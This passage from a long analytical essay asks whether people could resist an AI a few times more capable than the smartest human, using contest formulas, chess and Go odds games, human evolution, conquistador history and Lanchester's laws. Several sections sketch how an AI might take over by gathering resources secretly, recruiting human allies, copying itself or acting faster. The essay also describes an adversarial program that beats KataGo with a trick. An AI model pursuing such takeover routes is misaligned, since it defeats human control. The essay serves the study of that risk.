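| m = 1 | 99 | 990 | 99,000 |
| m = 2 | 9.95 | 99.5 | 9,950 |
| m = 5 | 2.5 | 25 | 2,500 |

The table shows a several-fold threshold only where resources are equal and the contest is decisive. A more decisive contest lowers the ratio the AI needs when resources are equal, but it doesn't reduce the handicap of having fewer resources. With a thousandth of people's resources, the AI needs a ratio a thousand times larger, however decisive the contest is.

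Decisiveness can even reduce the AI's chance of winning, because it favours whichever side has greater effective strength. A five-fold system with a thousandth of people's resources has an effective strength of 0.005. It wins about one contest in 200 if m is 1, and about one in 40,000 if m is 2. A thousand-fold system with the same resources has even odds, whatever the value of m. People could comfortably contend with the first system but couldn't count on contending with the second, so saturation would be false.

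The AI could escape this problem if it had time to gather resources unopposed. If m is 5, a five-fold system needs about half as many resources as people have to reach 0.99. If it started with a thousandth of what people have and doubled its resources every month, it would take nine months. If m is 2, it needs twice as many resources as people have, which takes eleven months, so a much less decisive contest delays it by only two months. A thousand-fold system would need about six weeks if m were 5, even if it doubled its resources no faster. Extra capability therefore matters if people might notice and intervene during those months. If they never would, both systems eventually reach 0.99 and saturation holds again.

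A long conflict might be extremely decisive or only moderately so, depending on how closely its decisions are linked. An edge of 1.2 to 1 in each decision becomes odds of about 5 to 1 over 101 independent decisions and more than 1,000 to 1 over 1,001. If we treat the edge as the capability ratio, the formula requires m to be about 8 in the first case and 36 in the second, but only about 2.7 when the 1,001 decisions fall into 11 groups.

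Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, found very little research that estimated these functions for actual warfare. Data on battles are scarce, and in the main historical collection, experts judged factors such as morale and leadership when they already knew who had won.

Jia and Skaperdas also explain how this formula relates to ratings. Taking logarithms turns a formula based on the ratio of two strengths into one based on a difference, like Elo's. A capability ratio of k corresponds to a lead of 400 × m × log₁₀(k) Elo points, so being five times as capable gives a lead of 280 points if m is 1 and about 1,400 if m is 5. This is another reason why "five times" means little unless we know the kind of contest.

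### The leader and a later rival

The same mathematics applies to pre-emption. In the earlier example of two laboratories, the system built in July is 200 times as capable as the one built in January. To have a 99% chance of beating it, the January system would need about 500 times its rival's resources if m were 5, and about 2,000 times if m were 2. If the January system doubled its resources every month while its rival's stayed the same, it would have only 64 times its original resources after six months.

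Steps 2 and 4 are in tension. If resources count for little against superior ability, as a defender of step 2 might argue, then a more capable rival could overcome the leader's head start. A defender of step 4 who argues that a head start in resources is decisive has to explain how the first system overcame people's much larger one. The steps can both be true if the first system gathers resources before anyone opposes it, or if it can stop a rival from being built. But the argument then depends on what happens before opponents or rivals appear, which we can't infer from the capability ratio alone.

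### How much depends on the formula

The model is an illustration, and its main assumption is that ability multiplies resources. An AI with five times human ability and one computer would be equivalent to a human-level opponent with five computers. In reality, ability might be useless without some minimum of equipment, or it might let the AI find resources that nobody had thought to guard, so that a system with almost nothing could be well supplied within a month.

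Jia and Skaperdas describe a different way to represent an advantage that doesn't come from having more resources, such as a strong defensive position. They put the multiplier outside the exponent, so the odds would be k × r^m and greater decisiveness (m) would no longer amplify ability (k). To reach odds of 99 to 1 with equal resources, an AI would need to be 99 times as capable, not just several times, whatever the value of m. With a thousandth of the resources and m equal to 2, it would need to be 99 million times as capable.

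The possibility of a stalemate also raises the threshold. In one version that Jia and Skaperdas discuss, a side wins outright only if it outperforms its opponent by a large enough margin, which the formula represents by multiplying the opponent's strength by a factor greater than 1. If the factor were 10, an AI with equal resources would need to be 4 times as capable instead of 2.5 when m is 5, and about 31 times as capable instead of 10 when m is 2. A stalemate would be good enough for people if it kept the AI contained.

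Hirshleifer thought that economists had neglected formulas based on the difference between the two sides' resources. Under these formulas, a side that commits nothing still has some chance of winning, whereas under Tullock's formula it loses everything to an opponent that commits anything. With one of the settings Hirshleifer plots, that chance is 1.8% against an opponent that commits 100 units. He considered difference formulas more realistic when there are places to hide, information is poor, or the winner becomes tired or distracted.

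The size of the forces then matters as well as their ratio. At the same setting, an effective strength of 5 against 1 gives the stronger side a 54% chance of winning, while 500 against 100 makes its victory all but certain. A five-fold AI might therefore have little advantage in a small incident but an overwhelming one in a conflict involving much of the economy, provided it had matched people's resources by then.

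### Eight steps in a video game

*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, an essay on an online forum, argues that an AI could take power from people, and would probably kill them, if it made decisions slightly more consistently than "any combination of humans adversarial to it". That is a higher bar than the smartest individual, so the AI would need a larger lead over that person than the word "slightly" suggests.

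The essay's example is Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. Ratings run from 0 to about 14,000, and an average player has 2,000 to 2,500. Under the essay's assumption, a player who gains 1,500 points can raise their team's chance of winning an otherwise even game from 50% to about 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. Rising from 2,000 to 14,000 takes eight such gains. Multiplying the odds by 3 eight times gives 6,561 to 1, so one of the best players in the world would almost never lose a game among average players.

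This illustrates how far skill can go. No single step is remarkable, and people have climbed all eight with ordinary human brains. According to the essay, players improve largely by removing weaknesses that opponents could exploit, so the best players can seem unbeatable without doing anything mysterious.

It doesn't show that a slight advantage is enough, though. One step up gives a 75% chance of winning, two steps give 90%, and a 99% chance takes more than four. The figure of 6,561 to 1 comes from the full distance between an average player and the best in the world, which is enormous by the game's standards.

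The multiplication is also uncertain. Jerdee and Newman define a level of skill as a gap at which the better player wins 73% of the time, which is close to the essay's step. They found that a typical pair of players was only 1.2 levels apart in online chess and 1.8 in tournaments of another video game, Super Smash Bros. Melee. Normal matches therefore provide little evidence about a gap of eight levels. The essay suggests that multiplying the odds understates the top player's advantage, because better players also cope better with randomness. But if pure luck settled even one game in a hundred, nobody could have odds better than 199 to 1.

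A deeper problem is the essay's definition of intelligence as the ability to choose what happens despite opposition. Under this definition, a system more intelligent than all of humanity would necessarily prevail. But skill at games, science or programming would not show that a system was more intelligent in this sense. We would first have to know whether people could resist it, which is the question at issue.

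The example also assumes an "otherwise even game", in which both teams start with the same resources and follow the same rules. Neither can call in a thousand more players or switch off the other's computers. If the team with the world's best player has only a thousandth of the other side's resources, then under the contest function the odds of 6,561 to 1 in its favor fall to about 6.6 to 1 when m is 1. When m is 2, the odds become about 152 to 1 against, so the team loses more than 99% of the time.

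## What do chess and Go show about skill against a head start?

Games are the one setting where people regularly face opponents far better than the best human, under fixed rules and with recorded results. They also allow unequal starts. A stronger chess player can give "odds" by starting without one of their pieces, and a weaker Go player can put extra stones on the board before play. If the formulas for contests are a fair guide, a big enough handicap should cancel a big lead in ability, and further gains in ability should then start to affect the result.

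### Even terms

CCRL (2026), a team that runs matches between chess programs, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3,792 on its May list for blitz, or fast chess. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, has a rating of 2,804, according to the Bulgarian news report *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (Sportal.bg, 2026). Taken at face value, the 988-point gap means Carlsen would score about one point in 300 games.

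But Elo differences only mean something among players who share opponents, and these two ratings come from separate pools. CCRL uses games between programs, while the international chess federation, FIDE, uses games between people. CCRL's own lists also differ. In February it rated the newer Stockfish 18 at 4,103 on its list for Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions. In the contest formula, a lead of 988 points makes an engine about 300 times as capable as Carlsen if decisiveness is 1, and about 3 times as capable if it is 5.

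Chess matches between people and engines at even material have been too one-sided to interest spectators for more than 20 years, according to Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024), a post on the blog of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself. Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* reports that Tang, a grandmaster, scored only 4 points out of 44 against an early version of Leela. That is about nine points per hundred games, so later progress could take at most those nine from a player of his strength. At even material, then, the benefit of greater skill has largely saturated.

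### An amateur with an extra queen

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tried to find out how much of a head start an ordinary player needs against the chess engine Stockfish 14. titotal played it at full strength, with about one second of thinking per move. titotal's rating was roughly 1,100, which implies one win in 1.3 million games on even terms.

When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won two games and lost two. Without a rook, it won about 20 games in a row before titotal drew one, and titotal needed about 30 more to win. Without a knight, Stockfish won every game.

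titotal's method was to avoid blunders and trade pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, a full army is worth 39 points and one without a queen 30, a lead of 30%. Once both sides have traded off their bishops and knights, the count is 27 to 18, a lead of 50%, and the engine has fewer pieces left to set traps with. A rook is nominally worth only one point less than two bishops, but it sits in the corner for much of the game. titotal was in effect playing the opening on equal terms, and by the time the extra rook came into play, Stockfish had usually won back most of the lead. Resources that people can't use early may not protect them.

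titotal was answering Robert Miles, who had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster and concluded that you can't expect to beat a superior opponent. The amateur in this experiment could, given an extra queen.

Other players discussing the essay *When do brains beat brawn in chess* on the forum LessWrong pointed out a serious weakness in the result. Stockfish assumes that its opponent will find the best reply, so it won't try a trap that a perfect player would see through. One contributor compared it to an AI that refuses to send a dangerous design to a laboratory because it assumes that the staff will understand the design. Human grandmasters don't have this problem. Hikaru Nakamura gave up his queen in every game of a series on chess.com and still climbed to a rating of 2,500. However, the games were fast, and he gave up the queen during play, which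 is an easier handicap than starting without it.

### Programs built to start behind

Leela's developers trained a network specifically for odds games. According to Marcogio9, it learned from knight-odds games between the original version and an engine that imitates strong human play. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports two matches that come close to a controlled comparison of the general-purpose and specialised networks. In March 2024, grandmaster David Navara beat a strong general-purpose network that was playing without a knight. In December, Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical, lost to the specialised network at the same handicap. In games with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move, Leela scored 25% against Navara and 80% against Liang.

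The table lists the main results, with time limits in minutes per player plus seconds added per move. The reports come from the project itself.

| Human side | Leela starts without | Time limit | Leela's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | a knight | fast, including 3+2 | 3 of 10 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 (unofficial) | a knight | 15+10 | 15 of 18 |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | a knight | fast, including 3+2 | 9.5 of 14 |
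| Top-50 grandmasters, from February 2025 | a rook | mostly 3+2 | 44.5 of 59 |
| Players in Jerusalem, average rating 2,166, November 2025 | a rook | 90+30 | 22 of 31 |
| Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | a queen, against an opponent without a knight | 3+1 | 14 of 34 |

All of these people would lose to any recent engine at even material, so a stronger engine would do no better against them. Engine strength matters a great deal when the human gets a head start. An extra knight was enough for Navara to avoid defeat in March 2024, but it was not enough for Liang nine months later.

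In January 2025 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the odds-playing programs on his home computers, reported that Leela, playing without a knight, had scored 8.5 out of 9 in blitz against Fabiano Caruana, one of the world's best players. His report appeared in a forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Kaufman, 2025). At that speed an extra knight now gives the human almost no protection, and a better engine would gain little except the ability to give up more material. For each handicap, the engine's score seems to rise with its skill and then level off, and a larger handicap means the engine needs more skill to reach the same score.

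titotal's result probably wouldn't survive against this kind of opponent. In March 2025, Kaufman estimated the ratings on the site Lichess that people would need to break even with Leela at five minutes plus three seconds per move. The LessWrong thread *When do brains beat brawn in chess* quotes his figures: 2,550 when Leela starts without a queen, 3,050 without a rook and 3,200 without a knight. Carlsen's rating there was 3,131. titotal's was 1,200.

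The newest results test a handicap between a rook and a queen. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman describes offering $300 to the first titled player to make a winning score over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up a knight. After 300 games, mostly against international masters (the rank below grandmaster), Leela had scored over 86%, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Several grandmasters failed before Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, won by 20 to 14. He had a losing record on his first day and said practice against the full queen-odds program had helped.

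### Time to think

Longer time limits favour people. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares the program's results at two speeds when it starts without a rook. Leela performed like a player rated 2,909 in blitz, but only 2,321 when its opponents had 90 minutes each. The second figure may be a little low, because Leela often allowed early draws that weaker players readily accepted. Against the titled players in Jerusalem it performed at 2,417, about 500 points below its blitz figure.

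At the slower speed, the project estimates that a player needs a rating of about 2,400 to break even when Leela starts without a rook, and about 2,600 when it starts without a knight. By these estimates, removing a rook instead of a knight lowers the required rating by 200 points, and the extra time lowers it by more than 400. Even with the extra time, nobody in Jerusalem beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Lichess's analysis tool, and some players lost with 90 to 92%.

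### Strength and knowledge of the opponent

Stockfish is the stronger program, but Leela's odds version gets better results. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) separates these two kinds of ability. A chess program examines positions that could follow from each move, and examining more of them normally makes it stronger. Joshi varied the number of positions Leela examined and measured how often it beat a fixed opponent after starting without a queen.

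| Positions examined per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

As an ordinary chess program searches deeper, it focuses more on the opponent's best replies. When it is missing a queen, it eventually finds a strong reply to every move it could make. Kaufman explains that every move then looks hopeless, so the program picks the one that would delay defeat longest against a perfect opponent. Joshi's method stops updating the opponent's likely replies after a set number of visits to a position, so the program still allows for human-like mistakes while its own planning continues to improve.

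This is an exception to the earlier assumption that extra capability never makes a system less likely to win. With 25 times as much search, the ordinary version did ten percentage points worse, while the version that took its opponent into account did 24 points better. Extra search helped a lot when combined with that ability, but didn't make up for the lack of it.

A defender of step 2 can reply that a system several times as capable as the smartest human at many kinds of task would also be good at predicting people, and that may be true. But Leela's developers had help that such a system might lack. They tuned the program against an artificial grandmaster and chose its openings partly based on results against people, and by December 2025 the odds versions had played more than a million games online.

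The adjustments mattered in a slow match against grandmaster Joel Benjamin in January 2025. Leela did poorly on the first day without a knight. Kaufman's team concluded that Benjamin, with an hour on his clock, could see more than the artificial grandmaster, so they raised the search from 20,000 positions to 30,000. Leela won the rest of the match by one game, though Kaufman admits that luck may have played a part. An AI in its first serious conflict with people might not get a chance to adjust after a poor start.

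### Handicaps and a blind spot in Go

The evidence on handicaps in Go is thinner. A contributor to *When do brains beat brawn in chess* reports from experience that KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, can give the world's best players three or four stones and have an even game. KataGo's main developer says in the same thread that it has had relatively little training for weaker opponents. In some practice games, one side gets up to eight times as much search as the other and learns to steer towards positions where the weaker side is likely to make mistakes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) say in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that a professional with nine extra stones would beat any opponent, human or machine, virtually every time. If both claims are right, about five more stones would turn an even game into one the machine almost always loses.

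Wang and colleagues tested whether KataGo could be beaten without a head start by training a second program purely to defeat it. This attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before it loses the ring.

The attacker won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that was much stronger than any human. The attacker otherwise plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied its games and then used its trick without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the trick to beat several other leading Go programs.

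Repairing the fault has proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers had added examples of the trick to its training, which stopped the original attacker. Retrained attackers still won 65% of games against the best network from the end of 2023, and 56% against one from May 2024 that used far more search.
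- The researchers put another version through nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, beat it in 81% of games. That attacker won only 4% when the defender searched eight times as much, but the ninth-round attacker won 42% against a defender with far more search still.
- A program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer, lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker.

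Defending against any one fixed attack took few resources, and Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. But none of their defences made the AI as robust as a human player, who can easily learn to avoid the trick.

Ratings measure how a player does against the usual range of opponents. Step 2 makes the stronger claim that a system would prevail whatever people tried. KataGo was rated far above human players but could still be beaten, so a long record of victories over people wouldn't prove that people had no way to win. Here too, a gain in capability far past human level changed the results. When KataGo searched about 2,400 times as much, the attacker's win rate fell from 97% to 72%, though a single move could then take over an hour on a good home computer.

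People can't count on finding such a weakness in time. Players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had found this one. Finding it took them more than 2,000 days of graphics-processor time and unlimited queries to a copy of KataGo that never changed in response. An AI's developers have that kind of access before they release it. People trying to stop an escaped system might not, and the system might correct the fault after its first defeat.

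### Where the comparison breaks down

In some ways, games overstate people's chances in a real conflict. Both chess players can see the whole board and know that a game is in progress. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* points out that, outside games, a system could build up its resources in secret. A chess engine also has to wait its turn. If an AI could act a thousand times for each human action, people would lose the time that helped them so much in Jerusalem.

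Games also limit what skill can do. A child who knows noughts and crosses can draw with any machine, because the game has so few possible moves. The world has vastly more, including some that no one has thought of. Go players had studied their game for centuries when AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, broke with conventional wisdom by playing Move 37, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts. Everyone at least knew that the move was legal, whereas people don't have a complete list of what is possible in biology or computer security. Surprises can also help the weaker side, as when KataGo lost to a trick that no one had thought of.

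Other differences favour people. They can change the rules, which a chess player can't. In the LessWrong thread, one contributor thought that Nazi Germany's forgery of British banknotes could have destroyed the whole system of money. Another replied that the government could have used tax and bank records to restore people's fortunes and then issued safer notes. People can also attack the machines that an AI runs on, and titotal remarks that an AI would find it hard to outthink a missile heading for its server farm. They could have help from less capable AI systems that they control. Chance, which is almost absent from chess, also sometimes helps the weaker side.

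A handicap is also worth more to a player who knows how to use it. titotal quotes an estimate by Kaufman that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near international master level, perhaps 600 to one rated 1,800, and about 50 to an average eight-year-old. Humanity's lead in money, factories and armies could likewise be worth a great deal or very little, depending on how well people use it. One contributor to the LessWrong thread thinks that people are as bad at real life as a four-year-old who is playing chess for the third time and forgetting half the rules. If so, even an enormous lead in resources might not save them from a system that was only somewhat better. If people are closer to the master, who protects a lead by trading pieces and avoiding blunders, a system a few times more capable than the smartest human could lose.

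## What do human evolution and past wars show?

In evolution and war, unlike in a chess game, one side can recruit members of the other and knowledge can build up over generations. Both have mattered a great deal in real conflicts. Those who think people couldn't contend with an AI a few times more capable than the smartest human take their best-known precedent from evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and chimpanzees cannot contend with us. Their survival in the wild depends almost entirely on what people decide. Supporters of this view argue that if a threefold difference was enough then, such an AI could put people in the chimpanzees' position.

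### Three times the neurons

The threefold figure is roughly right. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a way to count neurons by breaking brain tissue down into a liquid and counting the cell nuclei in it. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* cites about 86 billion neurons for humans, compared with estimates of 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain has the proportions expected of a primate brain with that many neurons, and only the total is remarkable. Humans seem to have much the same kind of brain as other apes, with more neurons.

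*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, yet elephants can't contend with us either. The usual explanation is that 97.5% of those neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. That leaves about 6 billion for the rest of the brain, whereas humans have 16 billion in the cerebral cortex alone, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Cortical neurons may well be the right ones to count, but if we choose that measure because humans come top on it, it isn't independent evidence that a threefold lead is enough.

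A ratio of neurons also measures what goes into two minds rather than how capable they are, and nobody knows how many times better a person is than a chimpanzee at getting results. The closest equivalent in AI would be tripling a system's computing power. Google DeepMind's researchers estimate that computing power grows about tenfold a year, which means it triples roughly every six months. No single tripling has left the previous generation of systems as far behind as chimpanzees are behind people.

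### What evolution was selecting for

Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that although human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, most of the difference in intelligence comes from how the brains work, which he calls their algorithms. If enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to produce a human, he reasons, evolution would probably have done it much sooner, because the size of an organ can change quickly.

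Yudkowsky also argues from the human brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. If a mutation had let the brain do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking had been worth little, natural selection would have kept the saving and the brain would have shrunk. Instead, brains grew as their algorithms improved, so he concludes that the improvements must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. He also sees no sign that progress became harder. By his dates, *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus* are 3.2 million years apart, and *Homo erectus* and modern humans only 1.8 million, though he admits that it is hard to say how much cognition improved in each interval.

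Yudkowsky uses this history to argue that an AI improving itself would keep getting large returns. The history also gives some support to step 2, because it suggests that the next increase in capability above human level could be worth as much as the last one leading up to it. However, the benefit he infers is reproductive success over millions of years, not success in a conflict.

In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) doubts that comparing humans with chimpanzees tells us much about AI. He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, do science or accumulate culture. These abilities eventually benefit a whole group enormously, but an individual gains very little from passing knowledge on to the next generation. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at these things. AI developers work directly on whatever makes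 their systems useful, so Christiano expects usefulness to grow more steadily.

His concern was how suddenly AI would improve, but his argument also matters for whether people could contend with an AI a few times more capable than the smartest human. Suppose, for illustration, that humans are three times as good as chimpanzees at thinking in general and a thousand times as good at building on one another's discoveries. If the second ability gave humans control, the precedent shows what a thousandfold advantage can do and is little evidence of what a threefold one can do.

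The AI researcher Richard Ngo examines Christiano's argument in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* and suggests that culture might become useful abruptly whatever evolution selects for. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the first failure comes after ten attempts on average, and at 95%, after twenty. So a small improvement in copying doubles the time a skill lasts, giving someone more time to improve it. But language is useless to the first animal that has it, because no other animal can understand it, and this favours Christiano's view. Ngo gives a 50% chance that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along, and a 30% chance that AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement. He stresses that both are very rough guesses.

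### Knowledge that accumulates

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that individual intelligence gets too much credit for human success, and that people dominate because they inherit an enormous stock of tools, techniques and habits that no one could have invented alone. He cites tests in which children aged two and a half did about as well as chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause and effect, but were far better at learning from a demonstration. He also describes European explorers who starved where local people lived well. Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior in 1861 after living largely on nardoo, a plant that is harmful unless properly prepared. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha, who knew how to live there, took him in.

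Henrich illustrates his argument with two imaginary populations. Geniuses work out a certain invention alone in one lifetime out of ten, and Butterflies in one out of a thousand, so Geniuses are a hundred times as inventive. But a Genius has only one friend to learn from, while a Butterfly has ten, and anyone has a 50% chance of learning the invention from a friend who knows it. If p is the share of Geniuses who end up with the invention, then

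p = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5p,

which gives about 18%. The same reasoning gives about 99.9% for Butterflies. While the invention is still rare, a Butterfly who has it passes it on to five others on average, so it spreads through the population. A Genius passes it on to an average of half a person, so it soon stops spreading. A hundredfold advantage in individual ability therefore loses to a tenfold advantage in connections.

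The timing of human dominance fits Henrich's account, because large brains alone didn't bring control quickly. People with brains of about modern size lived in Morocco about 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, so for 96% of that time everyone lived by hunting and gathering. Before farming, people had settled every continent except Antarctica and had probably helped to wipe out many large animals. But for most of their history they were too few and too poorly equipped to control whether chimpanzees survived as a species, and an unarmed person today would still probably lose a fight with one.

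An AI wouldn't have to wait as long, because it starts with what people have already written down. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* attributes the sudden rise in human power to each generation's new ability to build on the progress of the last, not to brains that suddenly became much better at learning. On this view, an AI that starts with human knowledge can't repeat that one-time gain, so we shouldn't expect another jump as large as the one from chimpanzee to human just above human level.

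Yudkowsky replies to this objection that people may have only just crossed the threshold, because speech is slow and every child has to learn everything again, whereas AIs could copy complete skills from one another. He also gives the strongest argument against his reply, which is that going from sharing nothing to sharing 1% of what one learns might matter more than going from 1% to 99%. In that case, a thousand creatures that shared 1% could outcompete a hundred million that shared nothing, but a thousand that shared everything might not outcompete a hundred million that shared 1%. Yudkowsky still finds it very hard to believe that we have already passed all the important thresholds.

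In Henrich's terms, an AI might be as inventive as a Genius and better connected than any Butterfly, which is a reason to fear it even if individual intelligence is overrated. But some of its advantage would spread to the people it was competing with, because they can learn from much of what an AI writes and use many of the things it designs. In this respect people would be better placed than chimpanzees, which can't read human books or use most human inventions.

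### Conquests that began with a few hundred men

The wars below were all fought between humans, and there is no good reason to think that one side was more intelligent than the other. They therefore show how much other advantages can matter. In an essay for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Daniel Kokotajlo argues from three early sixteenth-century conquests that a small force with better but not vastly better technology and strategy can sometimes take over a very large region.

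| Commander | His own soldiers | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519 | about 500 | the Aztec empire, with several million people | took the capital in 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro, 1532 | 168 | the Inca empire, which was much bigger | Spanish control complete by 1572 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506 | usually about 1,000 | states and port cities around the Indian Ocean | Portuguese control of key ports by 1513 |

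The invaders had better technology, but it didn't make them invincible. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk on the same cases, Kokotajlo notes that Spanish guns took two minutes to reload and that many of Cortés's men swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Cortés nearly lost his whole force several times. Some of Afonso's opponents had more cannons than he did.

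Kokotajlo thinks the missing factor was cunning in strategy and diplomacy. Cortés and Pizarro each took an emperor hostage and gave orders through him. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and expert training would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country much better. He attributes this to the Europeans' experience of this kind of conquest, which their opponents lacked. The Portuguese had spent a century building forts and seizing ports around Africa, and Pizarro had presumably studied what Cortés did.

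Disease is the most common objection. Smallpox spread through Mexico during the war, and the Inca empire was suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Afonso, and that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage. It then killed people on both sides, including many of Cortés's allies. But Afonso only tried to hold ports, which he could supply and defend with better ships, while Cortés and Pizarro overthrew whole empires and both had an epidemic to help them.

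The invaders also had many local allies. When a participant in Katja Grace's reading group cited these conquests as examples of a decisive strategic advantage, another pointed out that far more than a few hundred men fought, because local rebels joined the Spaniards, mistakenly believing they would be better off afterwards. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have allies too. A takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow in charge when the war ended.

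That is a reasonable answer, and companies and governments would have strong incentives to accept an AI's help. But it implies that Cortés's advantages helped him mainly by letting him recruit allies, rather than by overcoming a much larger force in battle. He landed outnumbered by several hundred to one, and by the final battle the two sides were roughly equal in size. In the contest formula, the resource ratio r rose from a few thousandths to about 1 before a modest k had to decide the outcome. People contending with an AI would therefore gain most by denying it allies early.

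### When conquest feeds itself

Kokotajlo describes conquest as a process of persuading people to obey. Each victory brings in allies for the next battle, so a conqueror can start small. A participant in the discussion after his talk compared this to the spread of an epidemic or a gene. If each victory adds more strength than is lost in winning it, the conquest keeps growing until no one is left to conquer, and its final size depends more on the size of the population than on the original advantage.

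This would give the several-fold argument the sort of threshold it needs. A conqueror just below the threshold would run out of strength after a few victories, while one just above it would eventually control everything, and greater ability would only speed this up. But the growth may stop for other reasons. Conquered people rebel, and holding them takes troops. Another participant remarked that large premodern empires seem to have reached a limit at about 60 million people. The Mongols ruled about 110 million, but their empire split within a generation. Distance and divided loyalties probably explain part of this limit, so an AI that could govern each province with a copy of itself might not face it.

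Successful conquests are also more likely to be recorded than failed ones. When asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He thinks they never met another great empire, so they aren't examples of defeat. Even if he is right, three successes are a small sample, and all three depended on experience. An AI would have no experience of taking over the world. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this, which is plausible, but we can't confirm it from the conquests.

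### Quality against numbers

How much better would each soldier have to be to win without allies? The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published the classic analysis in 1916. Let A and B be the numbers of soldiers on the two sides, and let a and b be how effective each soldier is. If everyone can shoot at any enemy, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA.

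It follows that aA² − bB² stays the same throughout the battle, and the side with the larger term wins. This is Lanchester's *square law*. The size of each force is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. A force outnumbered N to 1 needs soldiers N² times as effective to match its enemy.

Under the *linear law*, a force's strength is its soldiers' effectiveness multiplied by their number, so a force outnumbered N to one needs soldiers only N times as effective to match its enemy. This law fits a series of duels, as in a narrow pass where only a few people can fight at once. It also fits artillery fired blindly into an area, because a larger force presents more targets.

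Suppose 1,000 soldiers are each four times as effective as their opponents. Under the square law they are an even match for 2,000 opponents, and under the linear law for 4,000. The table shows what happens if they fight 3,000 opponents until one side is wiped out.

| How the 3,000 opponents fight | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| All together | the opponents win, with about 2,236 left | the 1,000 win, with 250 left |
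| In three separate groups of 1,000 | the 1,000 win, with 500 left | the 1,000 win, with 250 left |

Under the square law, the same fourfold advantage is enough to defeat a larger opponent that is divided, though that opponent would win comfortably if it fought together. Cortés gained more than a divided enemy, because many of his potential opponents fought for him. His 500 men could not plausibly have matched 80,000 warriors fighting together in the open, since each man would have needed to be worth 160 opponents under the linear law and 25,600 under the square law.

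The square law also suggests that an AI would have reason to make copies of itself rather than get smarter, since doubling its numbers would be worth as much as becoming four times as effective. But the equations leave out retreat, surprise, terrain and morale, and attempts to fit them to real battles have had mixed results. They also take effectiveness as given. Intelligence might contribute to it, but so do weapons and training, and a clever commander might gain more by fighting in a way that made the more favorable law apply than by making each soldier more effective.

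### The Gulf War

In 1991, a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait and lost about 240 of its 795,000 soldiers in combat, fewer than one in 3,000. In *Victory Misunderstood*, the political scientist Stephen Biddle (1996) calculated that this was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its rapid victory of 1967. Many observers attributed the low losses to advanced technology, and others to Iraqi incompetence. Biddle argued that neither alone could explain losses this low, because each greatly increased the effect of the other.

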